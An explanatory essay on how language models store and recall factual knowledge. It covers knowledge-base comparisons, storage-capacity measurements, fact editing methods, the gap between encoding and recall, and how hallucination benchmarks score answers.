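# Can language models serve as reliable stores of factual knowledge?

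## What a reliable store of facts would have to do

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and people now ask them for facts they would once have looked up in a reference book, such as the date of a treaty or the dose of a drug. The models learned such facts from text during training. The facts that a model can produce from its training alone, without looking anything up, are called its parametric knowledge. To judge whether that knowledge is reliable, we first need to establish what a reliable store of facts has to do.

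### How a model takes in facts

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight, and large models have billions of weights.

The weights get most of their content in pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a training algorithm then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of N tokens, the model's probability for the whole text is a product:

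p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

Pretraining raises this product for the texts in the training collection, whether or not they are true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that statements in the training text carry no "true" or "false" labels, and that the network is trained only on examples of fluent writing. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a rarely mentioned birthday, so a model that has not memorized it can only guess. Such guesses are a common source of hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact.

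Post-training turns the predictor into something that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the network on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own outputs, and developers reward some and penalize others. The rewards may be based on people's preferences or on automatic checks where these exist, as in mathematics and programming.

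Products built on language models usually include more than the model. ChatGPT can search the web, so a correct answer may come from a page it has just fetched rather than from the model's weights. Researchers who want to examine the weights alone run closed-book tests, in which the model has no search tool or documents.

### The proposal of 2019

The idea that a model's weights could themselves serve as a store of facts goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues. A knowledge base is a database of facts, usually stored as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Filling one from written text took a series of programs to find names, identify what they referred to and extract the relations between them, and errors at one step carried over to the next. Petroni and colleagues asked whether a language model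 could make these programs unnecessary.

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" used a fill-in-the-blank test. It turned each subject-relation-object triple into a sentence with the object missing, such as "Dante was born in ___", and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. The model scored a point if it ranked the right word first. BERT-large, which has 340 million weights and was trained to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia and a collection of books, scored highest.

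BERT-large's first answer was correct for 32.3% of 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. A conventional extraction program scored 33.8%, but it was given sentences known to contain the facts and help matching the names. On a smaller set of facts about births and deaths, BERT-large scored 10.5% and the extraction program 7.6%. BERT-large's accuracy varied widely with the kind of fact, from 74.5% on relations with one object per subject and one subject per object, such as capital cities, to 1.4% on dates of birth. On 305 general questions, BERT-large scored 17.4%, while a system that looked up Wikipedia articles scored 37.5%. When the right word only had to be among the top ten answers, the scores were 57.1% and 63.5%.

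This result was surprising for a program not designed to store facts, but the system it matched was weak. Always giving the most common object for each relation would have scored 22.0% on the Wikidata facts, only about ten points below BERT-large. Petroni and colleagues conceded that BERT might have learned only which words tend to appear together, and one of their examples suggests this. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the model's first five guesses were all Italian cities, which anyone might guess from the name, and it ranked Rome above the correct answer, Florence. Later studies investigated this possibility. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists several, including one that attributed the good scores to easily guessed names. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) describes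 how BERT's accuracy collapsed when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant sentence to the prompt.

BERT is outdated, but people still compare language models to knowledge bases. A single fact is enough to show where the comparison is weak.

### One fact in three stores

Suppose that a census in 2021 counts 24,310 people in a small town.

In a structured database, a curator records the triple (town, population, 24,310), along with the year and a reference to the census. Any program that asks for the town's population gets 24,310 every time. If the row is missing, the program gets nothing back, so the gap is obvious. After the next census, the curator changes one row. But a database is rigid, because it holds only the kinds of relation its designers planned for. In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) observed that all the major knowledge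 bases lacked relations as ordinary as who worked with whom.

An encyclopedia has a looser structure. An editor writes that a town had 24,310 inhabitants in 2021 and cites the census in a footnote. The article can also include other details, such as why the mill closed. A reader has to find the right passage, and an article on the county may still give the old figure because nobody updated it. But readers can use the footnote to check the number, and if they find a mistake, they can see which sentence to change.

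In a language model's training text, the same figure is one string among many. The text may include the encyclopedia article, several copies of it, a travel page that rounds the number to 25,000, and an older article with the 2011 count. Each passage shifts the weights a little, and after training there is no row for a curator to open. When asked for the population, the model computes probabilities for the next tokens. Most of the probability may go to 24,310, some to the 2011 count, and some to other numbers that are plausible for a town of that kind. If the town never appeared in the training text, the same computation still produces a number.

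Razniewski and colleagues saw this behavior in GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It correctly gave London as the birthplace of the mathematician Alan Turing, with a probability of 83%. Turing never married, which Wikidata records explicitly, but GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington", at 21%. It also named the astronaut Sally Ride as the first woman on the moon, though no woman has been there. GPT-3 is long out of date, and better training has removed many such errors, but its successors still store facts in their weights.

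### Six requirements

The strengths and weaknesses of the database and the encyclopedia suggest six requirements for any store of facts.

| Requirement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Of all the facts in a stated field, the share that the store holds, so that at least one way of asking brings the fact out |
| Accuracy | Of all the questions that people put to the store in that field, the share that it answers correctly |
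| Consistency across wordings | The answer stays the same when the wording or direction of the question changes and the fact in question does not |
| Warning of ignorance | The store abstains, or signals low confidence, on questions it would otherwise get wrong, and answers those it would get right |
| Correctability | Somebody can replace a wrong or outdated fact, the new one shows in every answer that depends on it, and no unrelated answer changes |
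| Traceability to a source | For any answer, the store can identify the document that the answer came from, so that a reader can check it |

AlKhamissi's *A Review on Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2022) proposed another list of five abilities, which *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) gives as access, editing, consistency, reasoning and explainability. Reasoning over stored facts is useful but not essential, since people rely on encyclopedias that do none. The list has no separate entry for indicating when an answer is missing, which is one of the sharpest differences between a model and a database.

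Models have the advantage in coverage. GPT-3, which wrongly said that Turing was married, also named three of his actual colleagues, a relation missing from the big knowledge bases. Measuring coverage is harder, because nobody can list what the weights contain, and a set of test questions finds only what its designers thought to ask. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a way around this. Researchers asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, about one subject, then about the subjects in its answers, and so on, until they had 100 million triples. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) put the accuracy of the result at 75%, well above older knowledge bases extracted from text and well below those that people curate by hand. Even a collection this large gives only a lower bound on what a model holds, as *GPTKB Studio* (2026) acknowledges, since other prompts might bring out more.

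A model can also hold a fact and still fail to produce it on request. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between encoding and recall. Coverage and accuracy therefore need separate definitions.

Consistency needs its own measure because a store can be consistently wrong, or right under only one wording. The 2019 test used one sentence pattern per relation, which Petroni and colleagues defended as giving a lower bound on what the model knows. Calderon and colleagues set a much stricter standard. They ask four differently phrased questions about each fact, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse, and collect eight responses to each. If c of the responses to a question q are correct and i are incorrect, the grade is g(q) = c / (c + i), and the model counts as knowing the fact only if g(q) is above 0.5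 for all four questions. A model fails if it can give a town's population but cannot name the town from a description that includes the population.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show how a store behaves when it lacks the answer. OpenAI reported results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but someone looking up a drug dose would be far safer with the newer one, which gave about a third as many wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of knowledge and hallucination, captures this difference with the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Calculated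 from the SimpleQA results, the rate is 99% (75 out of 76) for o4-mini and 33% (26 out of 78) for gpt-5-thinking-mini. A model can bring the rate down to zero by never answering, so it means little without the accuracy figure.

Weights seem least suited to meeting the requirements of correctability and traceability. GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing died in the town of" with Warrington, but he died in Wilmslow. A database curator would fix the row. Razniewski and colleagues could not see what to change in the model, and they judged retraining costly and its side effects hard to predict. A correction also has to carry through to related facts. Discussing tests on edited models, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) note in *Defining Knowledge* that if a footballer moves to a club abroad, the league he plays in and the country he lives in should change too.

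Razniewski and colleagues found a possible source of the Warrington error, a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near Turing's birthplace. They could not confirm it because the model kept no record of which text had produced the answer. Sources help people maintain a store of facts as well as trust it. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build knowledge bases, treats sources as essential for deciding which statement to discard when a new one conflicts with an old one. A model that retrieves and cites documents can supply a source for what the documents say, but not for what is stored in its weights.

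### Whether a model knows anything

An older objection is that a machine that predicts words does not know facts such as a city's population. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) takes this view of the model by itself, arguing that it predicts sequences without sharing its human readers' world, and so has no beliefs in the proper sense. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, grants that models reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but argues that they do not understand the reasons for it. Hila reserves the word "knowledge" for beliefs whose holder understands the reasons for them.

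Experts disagree about whether language models know things. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not currently know things and 11% said that they do. Among computer scientists, 31% said they do not and 34% said they do. The answer depends largely on what counts as knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3, a small open model from Meta, about the platypus. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses lay eggs. Llama-3 does not know that platypuses are mammals if knowing a fact requires that it fit with everything else one believes, but it does if knowing requires only that the belief lead to correct predictions most of the time.

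Reliabilism is a family of philosophical theories that judge a belief by the track record of the process behind it rather than by the believer's reasons. In Frank Ramsey's early version, published in 1931, knowledge is a true belief that is certain and comes from a reliable process. Such a process need not always yield truth, but it must do so well over half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the idea through David Armstrong to Alvin Goldman, who in 1979 made the reliability of the process the test of whether a belief is justified. Armstrong compared knowledge to the reading of a good thermometer, which people rely on even though it has no understanding of heat. Critics reply with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one. He suddenly becomes convinced that the President is in New York,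 and he is right, but his belief seems unjustified. Someone who believes a language model without having seen any record of its performance is in much the same position.

Testing a model doesn't require settling this dispute, because all six requirements concern what a store does when people question, correct or check it. In Goldman's example, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots and can fairly conclude that her method is reliable, even if he can't describe it.

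Any single act belongs to many types of process, each with its own success rate, which philosophers call the generality problem. A model's success rate at "answering questions" may be very different from its rate at "answering closed-book questions about the populations of small towns", so a figure for its reliability means little without the kind of question and the conditions. In another example from the same literature, Roxanne decides that her fuel gauge is accurate by noting, each time she looks, that the gauge reads full and that the tank is therefore full. She has checked the gauge only against itself. Testing a store of facts requires an answer key, a trusted record of right answers that does not come from the store.

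## How facts are stored in a model and why recall fails

Language models learn from so much text that it is hard to tell where a right answer came from. A model that gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography or memorized a quiz page with the same question. To avoid this problem, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing every sentence from about 50 templates. In one biography, Anya Briar Forger is born on October 2, 1996, grows up in Princeton and works for Meta in Menlo Park. No model could have learned about these people from other text, and the researchers had a complete answer key.

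### Why varied wording matters

Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order. The model learned to reproduce these texts almost perfectly, yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the birth date always came right after the name. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times still failed. But when each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, the score rose to 96.6%.

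To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time at the end of the name. Its accuracy stayed near that level until the word just before the employer, where it reached almost 100%. The model had tied the employer to everything before it in the text, including the person's birth date, birth city and degree. A question that gives only the name leaves out those other details. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right by the end of the name, so the model had tied the employer to the person.

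The first model had therefore encoded the facts but could not recall them. Putting questions into the pretraining text also helped. After pretraining on both the biographies and half of the questions, a model answered 86.6% of the remaining questions correctly, even with only one biography per person.

Descriptions of famous people vary in wording because many writers produce them. A small town's population may appear on fifty websites that all copied the same table. If recall depends on seeing a fact worded in different ways, those copies would do little to help. However, when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording of only some people's biographies, the model also answered better about the others.

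These findings come from small models trained on artificial texts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses the same kind of data, cites earlier evidence that small models trained on it store and use facts in a similar way to large ones.

### How many facts fit in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, used up to 20 million invented people to measure how much a model can hold. They counted in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a fact with D equally likely values carries log₂ D bits. Each invented person has one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The place of work adds nothing, since it follows from the employer. One person's facts therefore come to

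log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits.

For a model with P weights trained on N people, they defined the capacity ratio, in bits per weight, as

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ is the product inside the logarithm above. The losses p₁ and p₂ measure how badly the model predicts the names and the facts. If the model predicts every fact correctly and with certainty, p₂ is zero and each person adds the full 47.6 bits. If it guesses at random, e^p₂ equals S₀ and the facts add nothing.

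When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models reached 2 bits of knowledge per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for models from 1 million to 500 million weights, whether deep or wide. With 100 appearances per fact, the best models stored about 1 bit per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li call each appearance an exposure and count it whether or not the wording is the same.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the arithmetic is:

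- **1,000 exposures:** 7 billion × 2 bits = 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Divided by 47.6, that is enough for about 294 million invented people.
- **100 exposures:** 7 billion × 1 bit = 7 billion bits, enough for about 147 million people.

Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. This comparison is less certain than their other results because it depends on their own guess at how much knowledge the 20.5 billion words in those sources contain. The 2-bit figure is also for training text without junk. When seven-eighths of the text was junk and each useful fact had 100 exposures, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages with a special token, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

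Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate a higher capacity for similar models, about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. If a trained model gives a string probability p, someone with access to the model can encode the string in −log₂ p bits. The reduction, 704 + log₂ p bits, is how much the model has memorized about that string. The capacity is the largest total reduction they found for any size of training set.

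The figure of 3.6 bits per weight was measured on random strings, which nobody can ask questions about, and it counts any help in reproducing a string in its original order, even partial help. Allen-Zhu and Li instead counted only the tokens that state facts, and checked that fine-tuned models could answer questions about those facts. At 3.6 bits per weight, a 7-billion-weight model could memorize about 25 billion bits, but we cannot convert that into a number of answerable questions.

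Either figure means that a model cannot keep a copy of its training text. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorize about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one two-thousandth of that text. In their experiments, models memorized individual texts until they reached capacity and only then began to learn general patterns.

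Researchers now disagree about whether storage has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained tiny models on up to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures each and a careful search for the best training settings. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, far more slowly than in earlier experiments. But they separately counted the table that gives every person, place or thing its own row of weights, and that table grew with the number of facts. Random facts cannot be compressed, so as their number rises, most of the information must end up in the table. The result suggests the rest of the network can look facts up very efficiently, but it does not yet replace the 2-bit estimate for a complete model.

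### Where a fact sits

GPT-style models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers with two main parts each. An attention module copies information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward module works on each position separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts that matter when a model recalls a fact. They ran the same prompt three times:

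1. In the clean run, the model read "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicted "Seattle". The researchers saved all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model usually lost the answer.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

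Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Feed-forward modules accounted for up to 6.6 points at that position, and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. This fits the biography experiments, in which facts were easy to recall when the model had tied them to the name. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports reproducing the tracing results on Gemma-2-2B, a newer model from Google.

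Attention modules can store facts too. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward modules, models still reached about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, though, the removal cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

Meng and colleagues then tried to change a fact directly. Their method, ROME, treats one matrix W in a feed-forward module as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject, and the product Wk, the value, represents what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key k* for "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally, it replaces W with

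Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, so the new fact is stored. The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and directs the change away from them, so that other facts are altered as little as possible. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### Why a correction does not spread

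Changing one fact can require changing others. If someone edits a database to put Rome in France instead of Italy, they must also change the Colosseum's country or have a program that derives it from the city. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether edited models reflect such changes. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits, each with questions about other facts that should change or stay the same. The paper evaluates three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the chosen fact, but the models did poorly on most of the related questions.

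Later methods do better on some of these questions but not on others. *SUIT* (2025) compares three of these methods, MEMIT (ROME's successor), AlphaEdit, and SUIT itself, on 100 edits to well-known subjects. The examples in the table come from an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| What the question tests | Right outcome after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
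|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe also has Prince as a sibling | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Questions that start from another subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has Carminowe as a sibling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too | 13% | 100% | 100% |
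| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother stays the same | 22% | 60% | 50% |

The newer methods do much less damage, but they still fail to update other facts that depend on the edited one. ROME's design suggests one reason. It changes what the matrix returns for the key "Rome", but the model may store the Colosseum's country under the key "Colosseum", which the edit doesn't affect. A database program can follow the link from one row to the other, but nothing in the weights forces a model to do so.

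*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares the directions in which training would push a model's weights to make each of two facts more probable. The similarity of these directions strongly predicted whether an edit to one fact would change the other. Logical connection was a poor predictor by comparison, so an edit can fail to change a fact that follows from it and still alter an unrelated one. In the tests that *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reviews, edits carried over less reliably to facts that took more steps of reasoning to reach.

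Editing the weights therefore falls short as a way to correct stored facts. It can replace a single answer, but it cannot yet update the answers that depend on it or guarantee that unrelated answers stay the same. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, the best scores came from leaving the weights unchanged and stating the new fact in the prompt.

### Empty shelves and lost keys

Calderon and colleagues illustrate the difference between encoding and recall by asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model that answers incorrectly may never have encoded the fact, or it may be able to identify where Oasis first played but not which band first played at the Boardwalk. Both count as the same error in an ordinary accuracy score.

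They built a test called WikiProfile to tell the two apart. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

- **Two priming tasks** test encoding. The model reads the start of the Wikipedia article up to the point where Paterson's name should appear. In one task it completes the sentence, and in the other it answers a question about the missing name.
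- **Four closed-book questions** test knowledge. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each in a formal and a casual wording.
- **Four multiple-choice questions** repeat the closed-book questions with the right answer among four options.

As before, a model counts as knowing a fact if its grade g(q) is above 0.5 on all four closed-book questions. It counts as encoding the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two priming tasks. Calderon and colleagues asked the closed-book questions with and without thinking (intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer). They did not allow thinking in the priming tasks, because a model might then work out a fact it had not stored. They used the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles.

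| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The study covered 13 models from OpenAI and Google. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts according to the paper's introduction, or 26–34% according to its results section and Calderon and colleagues' later summary. With thinking, the failure rate fell to 11–12%.

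Smaller models lacked many of the facts altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion weights failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the one with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. As the models grew, a larger share of their errors were failures of recall.

**Rare facts.** Models do badly on obscure subjects, often called the long tail, and researchers have usually blamed a lack of capacity. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points.

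**Reversed questions.** In the reversal curse, a model learns that A is B but cannot answer a question that starts from B. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the source text, and 74% when they reversed it. Casual wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. The reversal gap largely disappeared with multiple-choice questions, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions but fail to produce it in one.

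The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation, however. A model given four bands can recall each one's bassist, since it learned the link from band to bassist. It could then pick Love and Money without having stored any link from Paterson to the band.

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. It helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini-3-Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5's reversal gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Recalling these facts requires no chain of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues suggest that thinking mostly supplies cues. For example, writing about the early days of Oasis in Manchester may help a model recall the name of a club linked to the band. Thinking also made the models trained for it more consistently correct, which more varied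 answers and luck would not explain. Gemma models that were only prompted to reason step by step became less consistent.

Gekhman and colleagues argued in 2025 that models have "hidden knowledge", facts that researchers can detect in a model's internal states but that do not appear in its answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that some of these facts might appear in the answers if the prompt looked more like the original training text.

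### How far the claim holds

Calderon and colleagues describe recall as the bottleneck for factual accuracy. Their evidence is strong for the facts they tested, but those facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers probably favor when choosing training text. They acknowledge that the result may not hold for facts from other sources.

Tests with more obscure facts suggest that recall may not be the main obstacle. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models with up to 1.6 trillion weights on about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. When asked about computer scientists with 10–50 citations, even the largest open model could not reliably name each person's subfield and one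 real piece of their work. Li tested only whether models could answer, so the models may have encoded some of the facts they failed to give. But if recall were the main obstacle, we would expect several years of better post-training to have improved accuracy more among models of the same size.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar dependence on size when they asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They graded each reference by how well its title, authors, date and other details matched a real publication. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

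quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of weights, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many publications added about 0.08 to the score. Ten times as many weights added about 0.22 in Meta's Llama family. The results of Smith and colleagues fit the older view that capacity limits what models can say about obscure topics, though they too measured answers and not encoding.

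A second doubt concerns the priming tasks. The model reads about 100 words on the subject before it fills the gap, and those words may allow it to guess, as BERT-large may have done from Conti's Italian name. If guesses of this kind count as encoding, some of the "lost keys" belong to empty shelves. Calderon and colleagues have several answers:

- They picked facts that the preceding text should not give away, and had a language model check each choice.
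- They ruled out thinking in the priming tasks, which should make it harder to work an answer out.
- The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when a pass required a grade above 0.99 in place of 0.5.
- Thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that models had missed, but at most about 20% of the facts that had failed the priming tasks.

The first two reduce guessing without measuring how much remains. The third does little to rule out guessing, because a model can make the same correct guess eight times out of eight. The fourth is the best evidence that the priming tasks detect something real, but Calderon and colleagues accept that inference could also produce part of that pattern. A direct check would test the model on facts newer than its training text, since any it completed correctly would have to be guesses.

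The definitions also widen the gap between encoded and known facts. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each item, independently of the others, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, even though every item was equally hard. This example exaggerates the effect because real results are not independent. The definitions cannot explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 missed 17% of its encoded facts on the two direct questions alone. It is safer to conclude that surrounding text from the original source makes a large difference to what a model can produce, and that some of this difference is due to recall.

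Other kinds of context can make recall worse. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared plain questions with questions that introduce the subject in a short story. For example, a plain question might ask for the capital of Germany, while the story version says that Alex has arrived in Germany and is heading for the country's political capital, then asks which city Alex is going to. They tested nine open models on 1,742 facts in five languages, and gave the travelers invented names so that familiar ones would not affect the answers.

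Accuracy was generally lower with the stories in all five languages. It fell most for questions about capitals, native languages and company headquarters, and hardly changed for questions about continents, perhaps because there are so few to choose from. In the Llama and Gemma families, accuracy fell less for larger models. All nine models were small, with at most 12 billion weights, so the leading commercial models may do better. But people often mention a subject in passing and ask about it later, so a model that passes a test of plain questions may still get the same facts wrong in an ordinary conversation.

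## How often models answer factual questions correctly

The scoring rule for a closed-book test can change which model looks more reliable. The table applies five rules to the SimpleQA (2024) results given earlier, where o4-mini answered 75% of the questions incorrectly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 26%. In the table, c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partly correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of abstentions. SimpleQA has no grade for partly correct answers, so p is zero here.

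| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | 24% | 22% | Whether the other responses were wrong answers or abstentions |
| Correct when attempted | c / (c + i) | 24% | 46% | How many questions the model declined |
| F-score | Harmonic mean of the two above | 24% | 30% | Which of the two produced the result |
| Hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 99% | 33% | How much the model knows |
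| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | −51 | −4 | Whether a score near zero comes from many errors or from many abstentions |

These rules also reward guessing to different degrees. Under plain accuracy, guessing can raise the score and never lowers it. Under the F-score, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the model's current score, so a model scoring 30% gains on average from a guess with a 16% chance of being right. Under the net score, a guess helps on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

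SimpleQA's designers had suggested subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, set the penalty at one point in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the first results. Artificial Analysis has considered a half-point penalty, which would make guessing worthwhile when the chance of being right is above one in three.

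### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the unsuitable ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program revised it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because the answer depended on one particular page. Artificial Analysis also tried every question on models from several companies and used the results to keep the test difficult.

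The test is closed-book, and its instructions tell the models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each response against the answer key. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, the key gives 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A response of "25" counts as partly correct, and "28.0" as incorrect.

GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at launch, 39%, but the questions are much harder than the ones people ask every day, so neither model was wrong about most of what people asked it. The questions are also all in English, with many sources from English-speaking countries, and GPT-5 may have had an advantage on questions it wrote itself.

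Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8. Its accuracy of 36% was slightly lower than GPT-5's, but its hallucination rate was 48%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Among open models, larger ones tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

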